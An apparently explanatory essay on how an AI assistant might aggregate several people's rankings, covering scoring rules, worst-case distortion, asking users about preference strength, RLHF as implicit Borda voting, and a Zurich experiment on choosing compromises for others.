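Apesteguia and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern. If higher utilities are more likely than lower ones throughout the range, the best scoring rule is concave, and if they are less likely, it leans toward plurality. But a mild tilt toward high utilities is not enough for B to win. If the probability density rises linearly from zero, s is 4/7, which is below the cutoff of 3/5. If the density rises with the square of utility, B and C tie.

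With three options, Pivato showed that any symmetric distribution leads to the Borda rule, whether it is a bell curve or a distribution in which people either love or hate most venues. With more options, symmetry is not enough. For seven options and a bell curve, second place should earn about 0.78 points instead of the Borda rule's 0.83, because a person's favorite tends to stand further apart from the rest.

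A simpler belief may be easier for a designer to check. Suppose that each venue is either fine or unacceptable to a person, and that tiny differences decide the order within each group. Let p be the probability that a venue is unacceptable. The second choice is much better than the last when exactly one of the three venues is unacceptable, which has probability 3p(1 − p)². The first choice is much better than the last when one or two are unacceptable, which has probability 3p(1 − p). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the middle score, s = 1 − p, which is the share of venues that a person finds acceptable. The assistant should therefore book B if that share is above 60 percent.

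### Caring about the worst-off user

So far the assistant has aimed for the highest total utility. Apesteguia and colleagues also considered a planner who still has only rankings and a distribution of utilities, but wants to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The exact rule for this planner is generally not a scoring rule, because the expected minimum of several utilities is not a sum.

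They found a close relative that is a scoring rule by replacing the true distribution for each rank with an exponential one that has the same average. The expected minimum of several independent exponential values is 1 divided by the sum of 1/e, where e is each value's average. The option with the highest expected minimum is therefore the one with the smallest total penalty, when each rank it receives adds a penalty of 1/e. For uniform utilities, the penalties are 4/3 for a first place, 2 for a second and 4 for a last, so B totals 10, C totals 12 and A totals about 14.7.

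On the standard scale, the new middle score is the old one multiplied by e1/e2. It rises from 1/2 to 3/4 for uniform utilities and from 1/3 to 11/15 for exponential ones. The assistant would book B in both cases, although it would have booked C to get the highest total. A planner who cared only about the best-off person would instead lower the middle score s to 1/4 for uniform utilities.

The approximation works for the five colleagues but not for every group. With uniform utilities, the exact expected utility of the worst-off colleague is about 0.24 at B, 0.14 at C and 0.10 at A. If four people rank the venues C, B, A and one ranks them A, B, C, the scoring rule with s = 3/4 picks C by 4 points to 3.75. But the worst-off person's exact expected utility is 0.227 at C and 0.239 at B, so a planner who wants to protect that person should still book B.

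A planner can also take a position between these extremes. It might believe that utilities are uniformly distributed but add up their logarithms, so that raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising someone else from 0.4 to 0.8. The logarithm of a uniformly distributed utility follows the mirror-image distribution in the table, so this planner also uses s = 2/3. Adding up square roots instead gives s = 4/7, the same value that results from believing that the density rises in a straight line.

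Two agents can therefore use the same scoring rule for different reasons. One may think that people's last choices are often terrible, while the other thinks they are no worse than one would expect but gives extra weight to people who do badly. The agents would make the same choice from any set of rankings, but they should respond differently to new evidence. If a survey showed that people's utilities for the venues are evenly spread, the first agent, which wants the highest total utility, should lower its s from 2/3 to 1/2. The second, which adds the logarithms of utilities, should keep s at 2/3. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether people who favor compromises are making such inferences or expressing such values.

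### What if the assumptions fail?

Users may not all have the same distribution. In one of Kim's examples, a second choice is worth, on average, half as much as a first choice to one person and two-thirds as much to another, so their second places earn 1/2 and 2/3 of a point. The same method could handle the unequal stakes from the first section. If the assistant knew that three colleagues cared a tenth as much about the dinner as the other two, it would give each of those three colleagues' first places 0.1 points. With s = 0.2 for everyone, A would have 2 points, B 0.46 and C 0.3. The assistant would book A, but it would need good evidence to justify giving some colleagues a smaller say than others.

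Independence between users is also doubtful, and Pivato cites voter data that contradict it. If a venue's quality affects everyone, other people's rankings are evidence of how much a user would enjoy it. When 99 colleagues rank a restaurant last, there may be something wrong with it, so the hundredth colleague ranking it second is weaker evidence that they would enjoy it. Shared errors also don't average out. If B turns out to be dull, it may be dull for all five colleagues.

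However, one of Pivato's models allows any pattern of agreement or disagreement in the rankings. It requires only that the utilities behind them vary independently from person to person, and he adds that the results would still hold if the utilities were not too strongly correlated.

The same scoring rule can still work in large groups even without a common scale. Pivato lets each person's utilities have an unknown multiplier, so that some people have far more at stake than others. The rule still works if the multipliers have the same average for everyone and are unrelated to the utilities. An earlier paper, *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013), reaches a similar conclusion for several other voting rules. The case of unequal stakes does not meet these conditions, because everybody who ranks A first cares ten times as much as everybody who ranks C first. If that pattern held across a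 whole company, more rankings would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong venue.

The way options are listed can also mislead the agent. Suppose the assistant uses the Borda rule and lists B twice, once with a table at seven and once with a table at nine, and all five colleagues slightly prefer seven. Two of them now rank the options A, B at seven, B at nine, C, and the other three rank them C, B at seven, B at nine, A. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four ranks, B at seven gets 10 points and C gets 9, although C was ahead before B was split. Nobody's preference between B and C has changed, but the rule treats B at nine as a separate draw from the distribution, so ranking B at seven above it counts as evidence that B is good.

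Screening the options changes the distribution as well. If the assistant has already removed venues that are too expensive, too far away or unsafe for someone with an allergy, terrible last choices should be rarer. Cutting off the bottom of the mirror-image distribution moves s from 2/3 back toward 1/2, although an agent may still want a high s for the sake of equality.

The assistant may also know something about each venue. If reviews show that people either love or hate A, while C is dependable, ranking A last suggests stronger dislike than ranking C last. The best rule then gives different venues different points for the same rank. This uses more of what the agent knows, but it treats the options unequally, and a user who dislikes the result could reasonably ask where the points came from.

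Designers can replace some of this guesswork with data. Pivato suggests surveying a representative sample of people about their utilities before choosing a rule to suit the answers. Boutilier and colleagues, who call the usual independence assumptions unrealistic, show how to learn the points for each rank from sample groups whose utilities are known. Their method works for any distribution of utilities, and the number of sample groups it needs depends on the number of options but not on the size of the groups. It finds an approximately optimal scoring rule, but another kind of rule might do better.

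The assistant could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose colleagues' past venue ratings averaged 8.4 out of 10 for their first choices, 7.2 for their second choices and 3.6 for their last choices. Then s would be (7.2 − 3.6) / (8.4 − 3.6), or 0.75, and the assistant would book B. The ratings would have to include last choices, which people seldom visit. An agent with no such data and no distribution it trusts can instead consider how badly each rule might do in the worst case, as the next section explains.

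### Asking users to compare the gaps

An agent can also tell a good compromise from a poor one by asking each colleague one extra question, whether their second choice is closer to their first or to their last. With uniform utilities, an answer of "first" makes the second choice worth 3/4 of a point on average, and "last" makes it worth 1/4. If four colleagues say that B is closer to their favorite, B has 3.25 points and beats C, which still has 3. If only three say so, B has 2.75 and loses.

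Kim studied rules of this kind and showed that they can beat every rule based on rankings alone. In his example with two people and three options, a second choice counts as high if it is more than about 71 percent of the way up from last to first. A high second choice earns about 0.85 points, and any other earns about 0.35. This raises the expected total utility from 1.58 under the Borda rule to 1.63, a gain of about 3 percent. Kim set the dividing line at 71 percent instead of halfway so that users would have no incentive to answer falsely.

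In *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, Gerasimou (2020) asks users to rank all the gaps between options. A user might say they prefer A to B more than they prefer B to C, without putting a number on either gap. His rule numbers each user's gaps from smallest to largest, then gives each option the number of the gap between it and that user's last choice.

With three options, the gap between first and last is always the largest, so a first place earns 3 points. A second place earns 2 if it is closer to the first choice and 1 if it is closer to the last. On a scale from 0 to 1, second place is therefore worth either 2/3 or 1/3. If every user considers the two smaller gaps equal, the rule is the same as Borda's. For the five colleagues, it favors compromises slightly less than the rule based on uniform utilities does. B wins only if all five say that it is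 closer to their favorite than to their last choice, and it ties with C if four do.

The number of questions grows quickly, since ten options have 45 gaps between them. Gerasimou also has to assume that gaps can be compared between people by their positions in equally long lists, so that if a gap comes higher in Ann's list than in Ben's, Ann feels more strongly about it. With three options, this implies that everyone prefers their first choice to their last equally strongly. The poor compromise and the unequal stakes still look identical under this assumption, because all five colleagues rank their gaps the same way in both.

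## How much welfare can be lost by choosing from rankings alone?

An agent with no trustworthy distribution of utilities can compare options by their worst case instead. An option's distortion is the total utility of the best option divided by the total utility of the option in question, under whichever utilities fit the rankings and make this ratio largest. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce on any profile of rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the first fifteen years of results.

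Rankings alone put no limit on the ratio, because one colleague might care a million times as much about the dinner as everyone else. Most studies therefore assume that each person's utilities are zero or more and add up to 1, as if everyone had one point to divide among the options.

If the assistant books C for the five colleagues, it may pass up an option worth almost three times as much. The three who rank C first may be nearly indifferent, with utilities of 0.34 for C and about 0.33 each for B and A, while the other two may care only about A. C's total is then 3 × 0.34 = 1.02, and A's is 2 + 3 × 0.33 = 2.99. The ratio approaches 3 as the three become completely indifferent, and no utilities consistent with the rankings push it above 3.

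| Venue booked | Worst case | Its total | Best total | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two are indifferent, the three care only about C | 0.67 | 3.67 (C) | 5.5 |
| B | Everyone cares only about their favorite | 0 | 3 (C) | No limit |
| C | The three are indifferent, the two care only about A | 1 | 3 (A) | 3 |

By this measure C is the safest booking and B the riskiest. The assistant can do better by choosing with a lottery. Boutilier and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the lottery with the lowest distortion for any profile. In this example, the assistant would book C with probability 21/43, A with probability 16/43 and B with probability 6/43, which lowers the distortion to 1.72. This guarantee applies to the average over the draw, so about one time in seven the assistant would still book B, which might be worth nothing to anyone.

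### More options, larger losses

With m options and n people, at least n/m people rank the plurality winner first. Each person's favorite is worth at least 1/m to them, so the winner's total value is at least n/m². No option can be worth more than n in total, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

Deterministic rules, which always pick the same option from the same rankings, can't do much better. Imagine 80 people and ten options. Eight of the options are each the favorite of ten people, and the other two, X and Y, are each the second choice of forty. If the rule picks X or Y, everyone may care only about their favorite, and the choice is worth nothing. If it picks one of the eight, the ten people who favor it may be indifferent among all ten options, which gives it a total value of 1. Those ten all rank the same option second, say Y. The forty who rank X second may like it as much as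 their favorite, so X could be worth 21. In versions of this example with more options, the ratio grows with the square of the number of options.

Lotteries reduce the growth to about the square root of m, and Boutilier and colleagues gave a simple rule that comes close to this. A person's k-th choice can be worth at most 1/k to them, because k − 1 other options are worth at least as much. The rule therefore gives an option 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. Half the time it picks an option with probability proportional to its total points, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. If the best option has a high total utility, it must also have many points, so the rule often picks it. If the best option's total utility is low, a random pick isn't much worse, because the average option is always worth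 n/m.

Under any lottery, the worst-case loss factor grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options. With 100 options, ten of which are each the favorite of a tenth of the people, any lottery gives at least one of those ten a probability of no more than 1/10. If that option's supporters care about nothing else and everyone else is indifferent among all the options, it is worth more than five times the lottery's average welfare. The simple rule's loss factor exceeds the square root by a slowly growing factor, which a more elaborate rule from 2024 removes, according to *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026).

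An agent that decides while options are still coming in faces larger losses. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) studies rules that must keep the current option or switch to each new one, and can never return to one they have rejected. With enough options, the distortion of any such deterministic rule can reach about two-thirds of the number of options multiplied by the number of people. If the restaurants will hold a table for a day, the assistant should see all the options before choosing.

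### Why plurality beats Borda in the worst case

When everyone has one point to divide among the options, only a first place guarantees an option any utility. A rule that picks an option nobody ranks first therefore has no limit on its distortion, a fact Ghasemi and colleagues use in their proofs. Plurality never picks such an option. Antiplurality ignores first places, so it easily can, as when it picks B for the five colleagues.

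The Borda rule can do the same. If one person ranks four options A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, B, C, A, then B wins with 4 points to 3 each for A and D, though it is nobody's favorite. Condorcet extensions share the problem. If three people have A, C and D as their respective favorites and all rank B second, then B is the Condorcet winner.

With three options, the score s for second place determines whether distortion is bounded. When s is below 1/2, a winner needs some first places, and the distortion is at most 9(1 − s)/(1 − 2s). This limit is 9 for plurality and 18 for s = 1/3, and it grows without bound as s approaches 1/2. When s is above 1/2, B can win with no first places, as it does when one person ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every concave scoring rule therefore has unlimited distortion.

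This counts against concave rules only if the aim is to maximize total utility. Distortion doesn't measure how well a rule avoids giving people their last choice.

### Utilities as distances

The agent can guarantee much lower distortion if people and options occupy positions in a common space and each person prefers whatever is closer. The space might be a city in which colleagues want a short trip, or a range of political opinions. The aim is then to keep people's total distance from the chosen option low, and distortion measures how many times larger that total can be than the smallest one available. The agent doesn't know the distances, only the rankings and the fact that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

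That limits the loss from booking C. Let d be the distance between A and C. Each of the three colleagues who prefer C must be at least d/2 from A, so A's total distance is at least 1.5d. Each of the other two is at most d farther from C than from A, so C's total exceeds A's by at most 2d. C's total is therefore at most 1 + 2/1.5, or 7/3, times A's, and by the same argument at most 7/3 times B's. A similar argument gives B a distortion of 4, whereas the earlier assumption put no limit on the loss from booking B.

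When people split evenly between two options, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, because half of them may be located at the rejected option and the other half midway between the two. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that there is always an option with a distortion of at most 3. A later rule called Plurality Veto finds one easily. Each option starts with one point for each person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the option that loses the last remaining point wins. For the five colleagues, C wins whatever the order of the turns.

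Lotteries can guarantee less than 3. Picking the favorite of a randomly chosen person gives 3 − 2/n for n people, or 2.6 for five. The best known guarantee was 2.753 until August 2026, when two researchers independently lowered it to 2.5. Shah then reached 2.1441, and Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. No lottery can guarantee less than about 2.1126. Shah obtained all his proofs with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, which also supplied main ideas for Cai and colleagues' analysis.

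These figures assume that the agent sees full rankings. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, consider rules that use only the number of people who prefer each option to each other one. The best deterministic rule of this kind has a distortion between 3.1828 and 3.8284, and the best lottery has a distortion of exactly 3. Using only these tallies instead of full rankings therefore increases distortion, but not by much.

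The assumption about distances fits travel times better than tastes in food, because it rules out some ordinary patterns of taste. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that, under this assumption, if Ann likes both a sushi bar and a steakhouse, and Ben likes the sushi bar, then Ben must like the steakhouse too.

### Are worst cases a good guide?

Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. In simulations and on a real data set, they found very low average losses for several scoring rules, including Borda's, whose worst-case loss is unlimited. Gölz and colleagues object to what the theory recommends. When everyone has one point to divide, it favors plurality, which few theorists defend, and it rates the Borda rule, Condorcet extensions and far cruder methods equally, because all of them have infinite distortion.

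The results also depend heavily on how one scales the utilities. Suppose each person's favorite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, instead of each person having one point to divide among the venues. C's distortion then falls from 3 to 5/3, and the venue that might have been better is now B, because all five colleagues may like it almost as much as their favorite. Neither scale can represent the unequal stakes described in the first section.

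Even B's unlimited ratio depends on where zero is set. If everybody gets one extra point from an evening with colleagues, whatever the venue, B's worst-case ratio is 8 to 5. Measured by difference, B is still riskier than C, but only modestly, because booking B can lose at most 3 points of total utility and booking C at most 2.

Defenders of the approach can answer that it requires no belief about how utilities are distributed, which is useful when an agent has no data and will make the decision only once. Cai and colleagues add that the model with distances need not be realistic, because a rule with low distortion does tolerably well in every space that fits the rankings and so is unlikely to behave absurdly in practice. This is a reasonable defense of the constant bounds, but a weaker one for bounds that grow with the square of the number of options, since knowing that the best option is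 at most 100 times better rules out very little. For an agent, the calculation on a particular profile is more useful than the guarantee for a whole rule because it shows what would make the choice wrong, which in the five colleagues' case is that the three who chose C hardly care about the booking.

### When should an agent ask?

The assistant could ask each of the three whether C is at least twice as good for them as their second choice. If they all say yes, C's distortion falls from 3 to about 1.8. If they all say no, B must be worth at least a quarter of a point to each of them.

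*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such questions limit distortion in general. In its simplest method, the agent has everyone's ranking, asks each person how much they value each of their top few options, and picks the option with the highest total of reported values. With m options and q questions per person, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/q. For three venues, that is 3 with one question and 2 with two.

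Unlike what C already offered, this limit of 3 holds even when people have different amounts at stake. Each person answers one question, reporting the value of their favorite, and the proof needs only the fact that their other choices can't be worth more to them. In the example with unequal stakes, two colleagues would report 100 for A and three would report 10 for C, so the assistant would book A. In the example with the good compromise, the same question leads to C, which gives 300 points instead of B's 400, and a second question corrects the mistake.

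The more sophisticated method searches each person's ranking for the point where options fall below some fraction of the favorite's value. It asks about the middle of the ranking first, and each answer halves the range left to search. If the number of questions per person grows with the logarithm of the number of options, the distortion is about the square root of the number of options. This matches the best lottery without using randomness. If the number of questions grows with the square of the logarithm, the distortion stays below a constant however many options there are.

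None of these results requires people to give exact values. Answers that are wrong by up to a fixed factor only worsen the constants. For the constant guarantee, questions such as "Is this at least twice as good as that?" also work, provided everyone has one point to divide among the options. Shah reports a newer result, with Soroush Ebadian, for a fixed number of questions per person. With two questions, the distortion grows roughly with the square root of the number of options or people, whichever is smaller, and with three it grows with the cube root. Five colleagues choosing among a thousand restaurants therefore gain a lot from two questions each.

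All these methods add up the reported values, so they face the problems of common scales and exaggeration that the first section described.

An agent can use the distortion of its intended choice to decide whether to ask users how strongly they feel. If four of the five colleagues ranked the venues C, B, A, the distortion of C would be 1.75. If all five did, it would be 1, and asking could not improve the choice. Questions are worth the interruption when plausible utilities favor different options and the decision matters. For a routine lunch with a clear favorite, the agent can guess. If a booking is expensive, hard to reverse and splits the group three to two, it is worth sending a few short messages, starting with the people whose indifference would change the result.

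### Models trained on many people's comparisons

The largest case in practice is the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual way to fit the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. It fits a single set of scores to everybody's comparisons, as if they all came from one inconsistent person.

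Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure ranks answers as the Borda rule does when people compare all pairs equally often. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score is predicted to win more often against every opponent, so it also has more actual wins. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda ranking.

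Developers have thus been using a voting rule without choosing one. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information slightly annoys the majority and is vital to the rest, but the comparisons record only which content people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the information out.

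The learned scores do put answers in order of average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. This resembles the assumption under which Borda's points are the best ones on average. But the paper also proves that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. As a partial remedy, it proposes learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. In a test on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A cautious version of the proposed method, which scored answers by the low end of the range, did so for 13 percent.

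Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object to the Borda rule itself. In their example, five people rank three colors:

| | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Blue |
| Second choice | Green | Red |
| Last choice | Blue | Green |

Red has 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained in the standard way would favor red, although a majority puts blue first. Without green, blue would win. This is less clearly a failure than the paper suggests, because nobody ranks red last and, if utilities are evenly spread, red has a higher expected total than blue (3 against 2.75). Blue is safer in the worst case, with a distortion of 3 against red's 5.5.

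Their alternative is the maximal lottery, which is defined by a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option a randomly chosen person prefers wins. A maximal lottery is a way of naming options at random that no opponent can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so it picks blue here and C for the five colleagues. For Ann, Ben and Cara, whose majorities form a cycle, it gives each venue a probability of 1/3. For the earlier five-person cycle, in which the majorities differed in size, it picks A with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5.

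Nash learning from human feedback approximates maximal lotteries by training a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of a rival model. Some researchers hope that this method will preserve minority tastes. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if training does not also keep the model close to the original, the model mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority. If rankings are random in the way the paper assumes, an answer that beats every other becomes rare as the number of possible answers grows. But when there is such an answer, the model always gives it, and the minority gets nothing, like the two colleagues who dislike C.

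### How much do training methods lose?

Gölz and colleagues measured the distortion of these training methods under a more hopeful assumption about people's choices. In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with some randomness. The more a person prefers one answer, the more reliably they pick it, and someone who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random. Choices therefore contain some information about intensity, which strict rankings lack. A number β describes how reliable the choices are. At β = 1, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73 percent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 percent of the time.

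In this model, distortion no longer grows with the number of options. For maximal lotteries it is at most (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), or about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. The Borda rule and standard reward learning both have a distortion of at most the square of this bound, about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, their distortion is at least about twice that of maximal lotteries.

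Some loss remains because a few people with strong preferences can produce the same data as many people with weak ones. Let β be 5, and suppose that 1 percent of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 99 percent value that answer at 0 and every other at 0.004. Every comparison then splits evenly, even though that answer is worth about two and a half times as much on average as any other.

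The gap between the methods widens in actual training, where developers keep a model close to its original behavior. Reward learning fits its scores mainly to the answers that people compare most often. If the original model almost never produces those answers, training has to favor other answers, whose scores may be in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. They also note that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits scores to users' votes in the same way, so its top model may not be the one that users value most on average.

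These are worst cases again, and the losses on real ratings look smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the utility each method provided using ratings they had set aside. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their own method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced this to 1.08, and its distortion for a group approaches 1 when the members share a favorite. A chatbot can often answer people separately, but this isn't possible when five colleagues want to eat together and need a single venue.

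## Do people care more about sparing others their last choice or giving them their first?

An agent can find a theoretical argument for almost any middle score. Guarding against the worst case favors a low score, believing that utilities are evenly spread favors 1/2, and concern for whoever comes off worst favors a high score. These arguments don't show which trade-off people make when they choose for a group. Ambuehl and Bernheim studied this with 405 students in Zurich. One of the profiles they used was that of the five colleagues, where two rank the options A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. 61 percent of the students chose B, everyone's second choice, and 38 percent chose C, the majority's favorite.

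The two economists first circulated the study in September 2021 and revised it in December 2024 as *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, the title under which the *American Economic Review* published it in May 2026. The main finding in the 2024 abstract is that most people care more about preventing others' least-preferred outcomes than about enabling their most-preferred ones. The 2021 version describes the student experiment at length, and the figures given here for that experiment come from that version.

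There was little earlier evidence. The closest previous study, by Ayça Kara and Murat Sertel in 2005, compared three rules on four profiles, and its participants made hypothetical choices between abstract options. Other researchers have asked people which voting procedure they prefer. To answer, a person has to work out what each procedure would do, and might reject a procedure that seemed attractive after seeing its results. Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore had people choose outcomes and inferred the rules from the choices.

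### Choosing for five strangers

The people affected were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each would earn $15 for doing one of five jobs: labeling 400 images, checking 400 tweets for hate speech, transcribing 400 spoken words, sorting 400 film reviews into positive and negative, or solving 20 rounds of a puzzle about matching apprentices with mentors. The workers first ranked the jobs. There was a 5 percent chance that a computer would draw two jobs at random and give the worker the one they had ranked higher, which gave workers a reason to rank honestly. Otherwise an unspecified process would decide, so they had no basis for ranking strategically.

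The students were the planners, and they usually chose from three plans, each of which gave the five workers five different jobs. They saw each plan only as a geometric symbol, along with the workers' rankings of the symbols. A planner who thought that nobody should have to read hate speech couldn't act on that opinion, because planners couldn't tell who would get which job under any plan.

These choices didn't affect the planners' own pay, which depended on other parts of the session. To make the choices matter, the researchers matched a random quarter of the planners with a real group of workers, whose profile was hidden among the others, so any choice could decide what five people would spend their time on. The symbols, their positions and the workers' colors changed from round to round, so that a planner couldn't try to compensate "the red worker" for an earlier disappointment.

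Each planner made 28 such choices. Before starting, they had to try every feature of the display and answer two sets of nine questions about the instructions without a mistake. Of the 143 planners the researchers asked, only 3 percent could name the Condorcet paradox and 2 percent the Borda rule. The rules therefore describe the planners' choices, but few planners can have been consciously applying one by name.

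The group's median age was 23, and 70 percent placed themselves on the political left. The next section covers samples of the general public in two other countries.

### Where the rules disagree

Ambuehl and Bernheim used 17 of the 42 distinct profiles for five people and three options. On the other 25, every scoring rule with s strictly between 0 and 1 picks the Condorcet winner, so these profiles reveal little about a planner.

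In ten of the 17 profiles, at least three of the five workers rank the same option first, but another option has fewer last places. A scoring rule picks this compromise only if s is above a cutoff, which varies by profile. The row with a cutoff of 3/5 is the five colleagues' profile.

| Rankings | Majority's favorite | Compromise | Cutoff for s | Chose favorite | Chose compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
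| 2 ABC, 3 CAB | C | A | 1/3 | 13% | **86%** |
| 1 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 CBA | A | C | 1/2 | 36% | **64%** |
| 1 ABC, 1 ACB, 3 BAC | B | A | 1/2 | 37% | **63%** |
| 1 ABC, 3 CBA, 1 BAC | C | B | 1/2 | 24% | **75%** |
| 2 ABC, 3 CBA | C | B | 3/5 | 38% | **61%** |
| 1 ABC, 1 CAB, 2 CBA, 1 BAC | C | B | 2/3 | **56%** | 43% |
| 1 ABC, 3 CBA, 1 BCA | C | B | 2/3 | **60%** | 39% |
| 1 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA | A | C | 3/4 | **72%** | 25% |
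| 1 ABC, 4 CAB | C | A | 3/4 | **70%** | 29% |
| 1 ABC, 4 CBA | C | B | 4/5 | **70%** | 29% |

A planner who chose the compromise in the first five rows and the favorite in the other five would have an s between 3/5 and 2/3. The majority of planners also switched from the compromise to the favorite after the fifth row, so if everyone used a scoring rule, the median planner's s would be in that range. For such a planner, sparing one person a last place counts 1.5 to 2 times as much as giving one person a first place.

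The University of Zurich's *Choosing for others*, an announcement of the published study, reports that people find it "far more important" to limit the number who must live with a very unpopular result. That describes some planners better than others. In the last row, 29 percent overruled four workers to spare one, while 70 percent sided with the four. Under a scoring rule, overruling the four makes sense only if sparing someone their last choice counts for more than four times as much as giving someone their first. The typical planner would overrule three people to spare two, but not four to spare one.

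These profiles also make the conflict with majority rule look more common than it is, because the researchers chose profiles for which the rules pick different options. If all combinations of five rankings were equally likely, a planner with s between 3/5 and 2/3 would reject a Condorcet winner in about 7 percent of cases, and one with s above 4/5 would do so in about 16 percent. An assistant that switched from majority rule to the median planner's rule would make the same booking most of the time.

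Two of the other seven profiles contain cycles. One is the five-person cycle on which the Condorcet extensions disagreed. In that profile, 91 percent of the planners chose B, which has as many first places as A, more second places and fewer last places.

In another of the seven, two options have the same numbers of first, second and last places, so they tie under every scoring rule. One beats the other by three votes to two, and planners chose it 62 percent of the time. This is modest evidence that some planners follow the majority when two options tie in this way.

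### Matching each planner to a rule

The totals can't show whether individuals were consistent, because people who each follow one rule could produce the same shares as people who switch between rules. To find out, Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each planner with the rule that best fitted all 17 of their choices.

They could not consider every conceivable rule. A rule may name any one of the three options as the winner, or any tie between them, which makes seven possible answers for each of 42 profiles and about 3 × 10³⁵ rules in all. They drew up a list of 22 from the theoretical literature:

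- Fifteen scoring rules, or ranges of s that the profiles can tell apart. Four have s below 1/2, one is the Borda rule, and ten are strictly concave.
- Four runoff rules, which drop the option with the lowest score and then hold a majority vote between the other two.
- Three rules that use head-to-head votes, requiring a simple majority, four votes out of five, or unanimity.

They also included an inverted version of each rule, which reverses everybody's ranking before applying the rule. These versions would catch planners who wanted to harm the workers, and about half of those who clicked at random.

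To allow for mistakes, the matching assumes that a planner follows a rule but, with probability ε, picks one of the three options at random. If one option wins under the rule, the planner chooses it with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others with probability ε/3. If two options tie for the win, the planner chooses each of them with probability 1/2 − ε/6. The researchers treated all the rules as equally likely beforehand, multiplied the probabilities of a planner's 17 choices, and selected the rule and the value of ε that made those choices most probable.

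In the three rows of the table where the cutoff is 1/2, the Borda rule produces a tie. A Borda planner who happened to settle every tie in favor of the compromise would look like someone with s slightly above 1/2, and the method would classify them as concave. If many people did this, it would inflate the main result.

For this reason, the planners also had to say after each choice whether any other option was just as good. Their answers had no consequences, but they had nothing to gain by giving false ones. In a second round of matching, a rule counted as matching a planner's choice for a profile only if it selected exactly the options the planner considered best.

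| Best-fitting rule | Choices alone | Choices and stated ties |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly concave scoring rules | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Runoff rules | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Condorcet | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Plurality | 1% | 0.25% |

The share of concave planners hardly changes when the stated ties are included, so how people settled ties doesn't explain that share. Almost nobody fitted the rules that require four votes or unanimity, or any of the inverted rules.

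The two most common single rules were the Borda rule and near-antiplurality (s above 4/5), which together accounted for 30 to 40 percent of planners. For a group of five, near-antiplurality with s below 1 is leximin on ranks, which uses first places only to break ties.

People assigned to the Borda rule followed it closely. They departed from it most often on the five colleagues' profile, where 16 percent of them chose B although the rule picks C. Those assigned to near-antiplurality followed their rule less closely, especially when one worker ranks the options A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, and two rank them B, C, A. The rule picks C, which only one worker ranks last but nobody ranks first. Instead, 32 percent of them chose A, which three workers rank first and two rank last. Even planners who usually avoided last places hesitated to pick an option that was someone's last choice and nobody's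 first.

### Could chance produce this pattern?

The method finds a best fit among 44 rules, including the inverted ones, for anybody, even a person who chooses blindly. The researchers therefore simulated 4,000 planners who picked at random on every profile and applied the same method to them.

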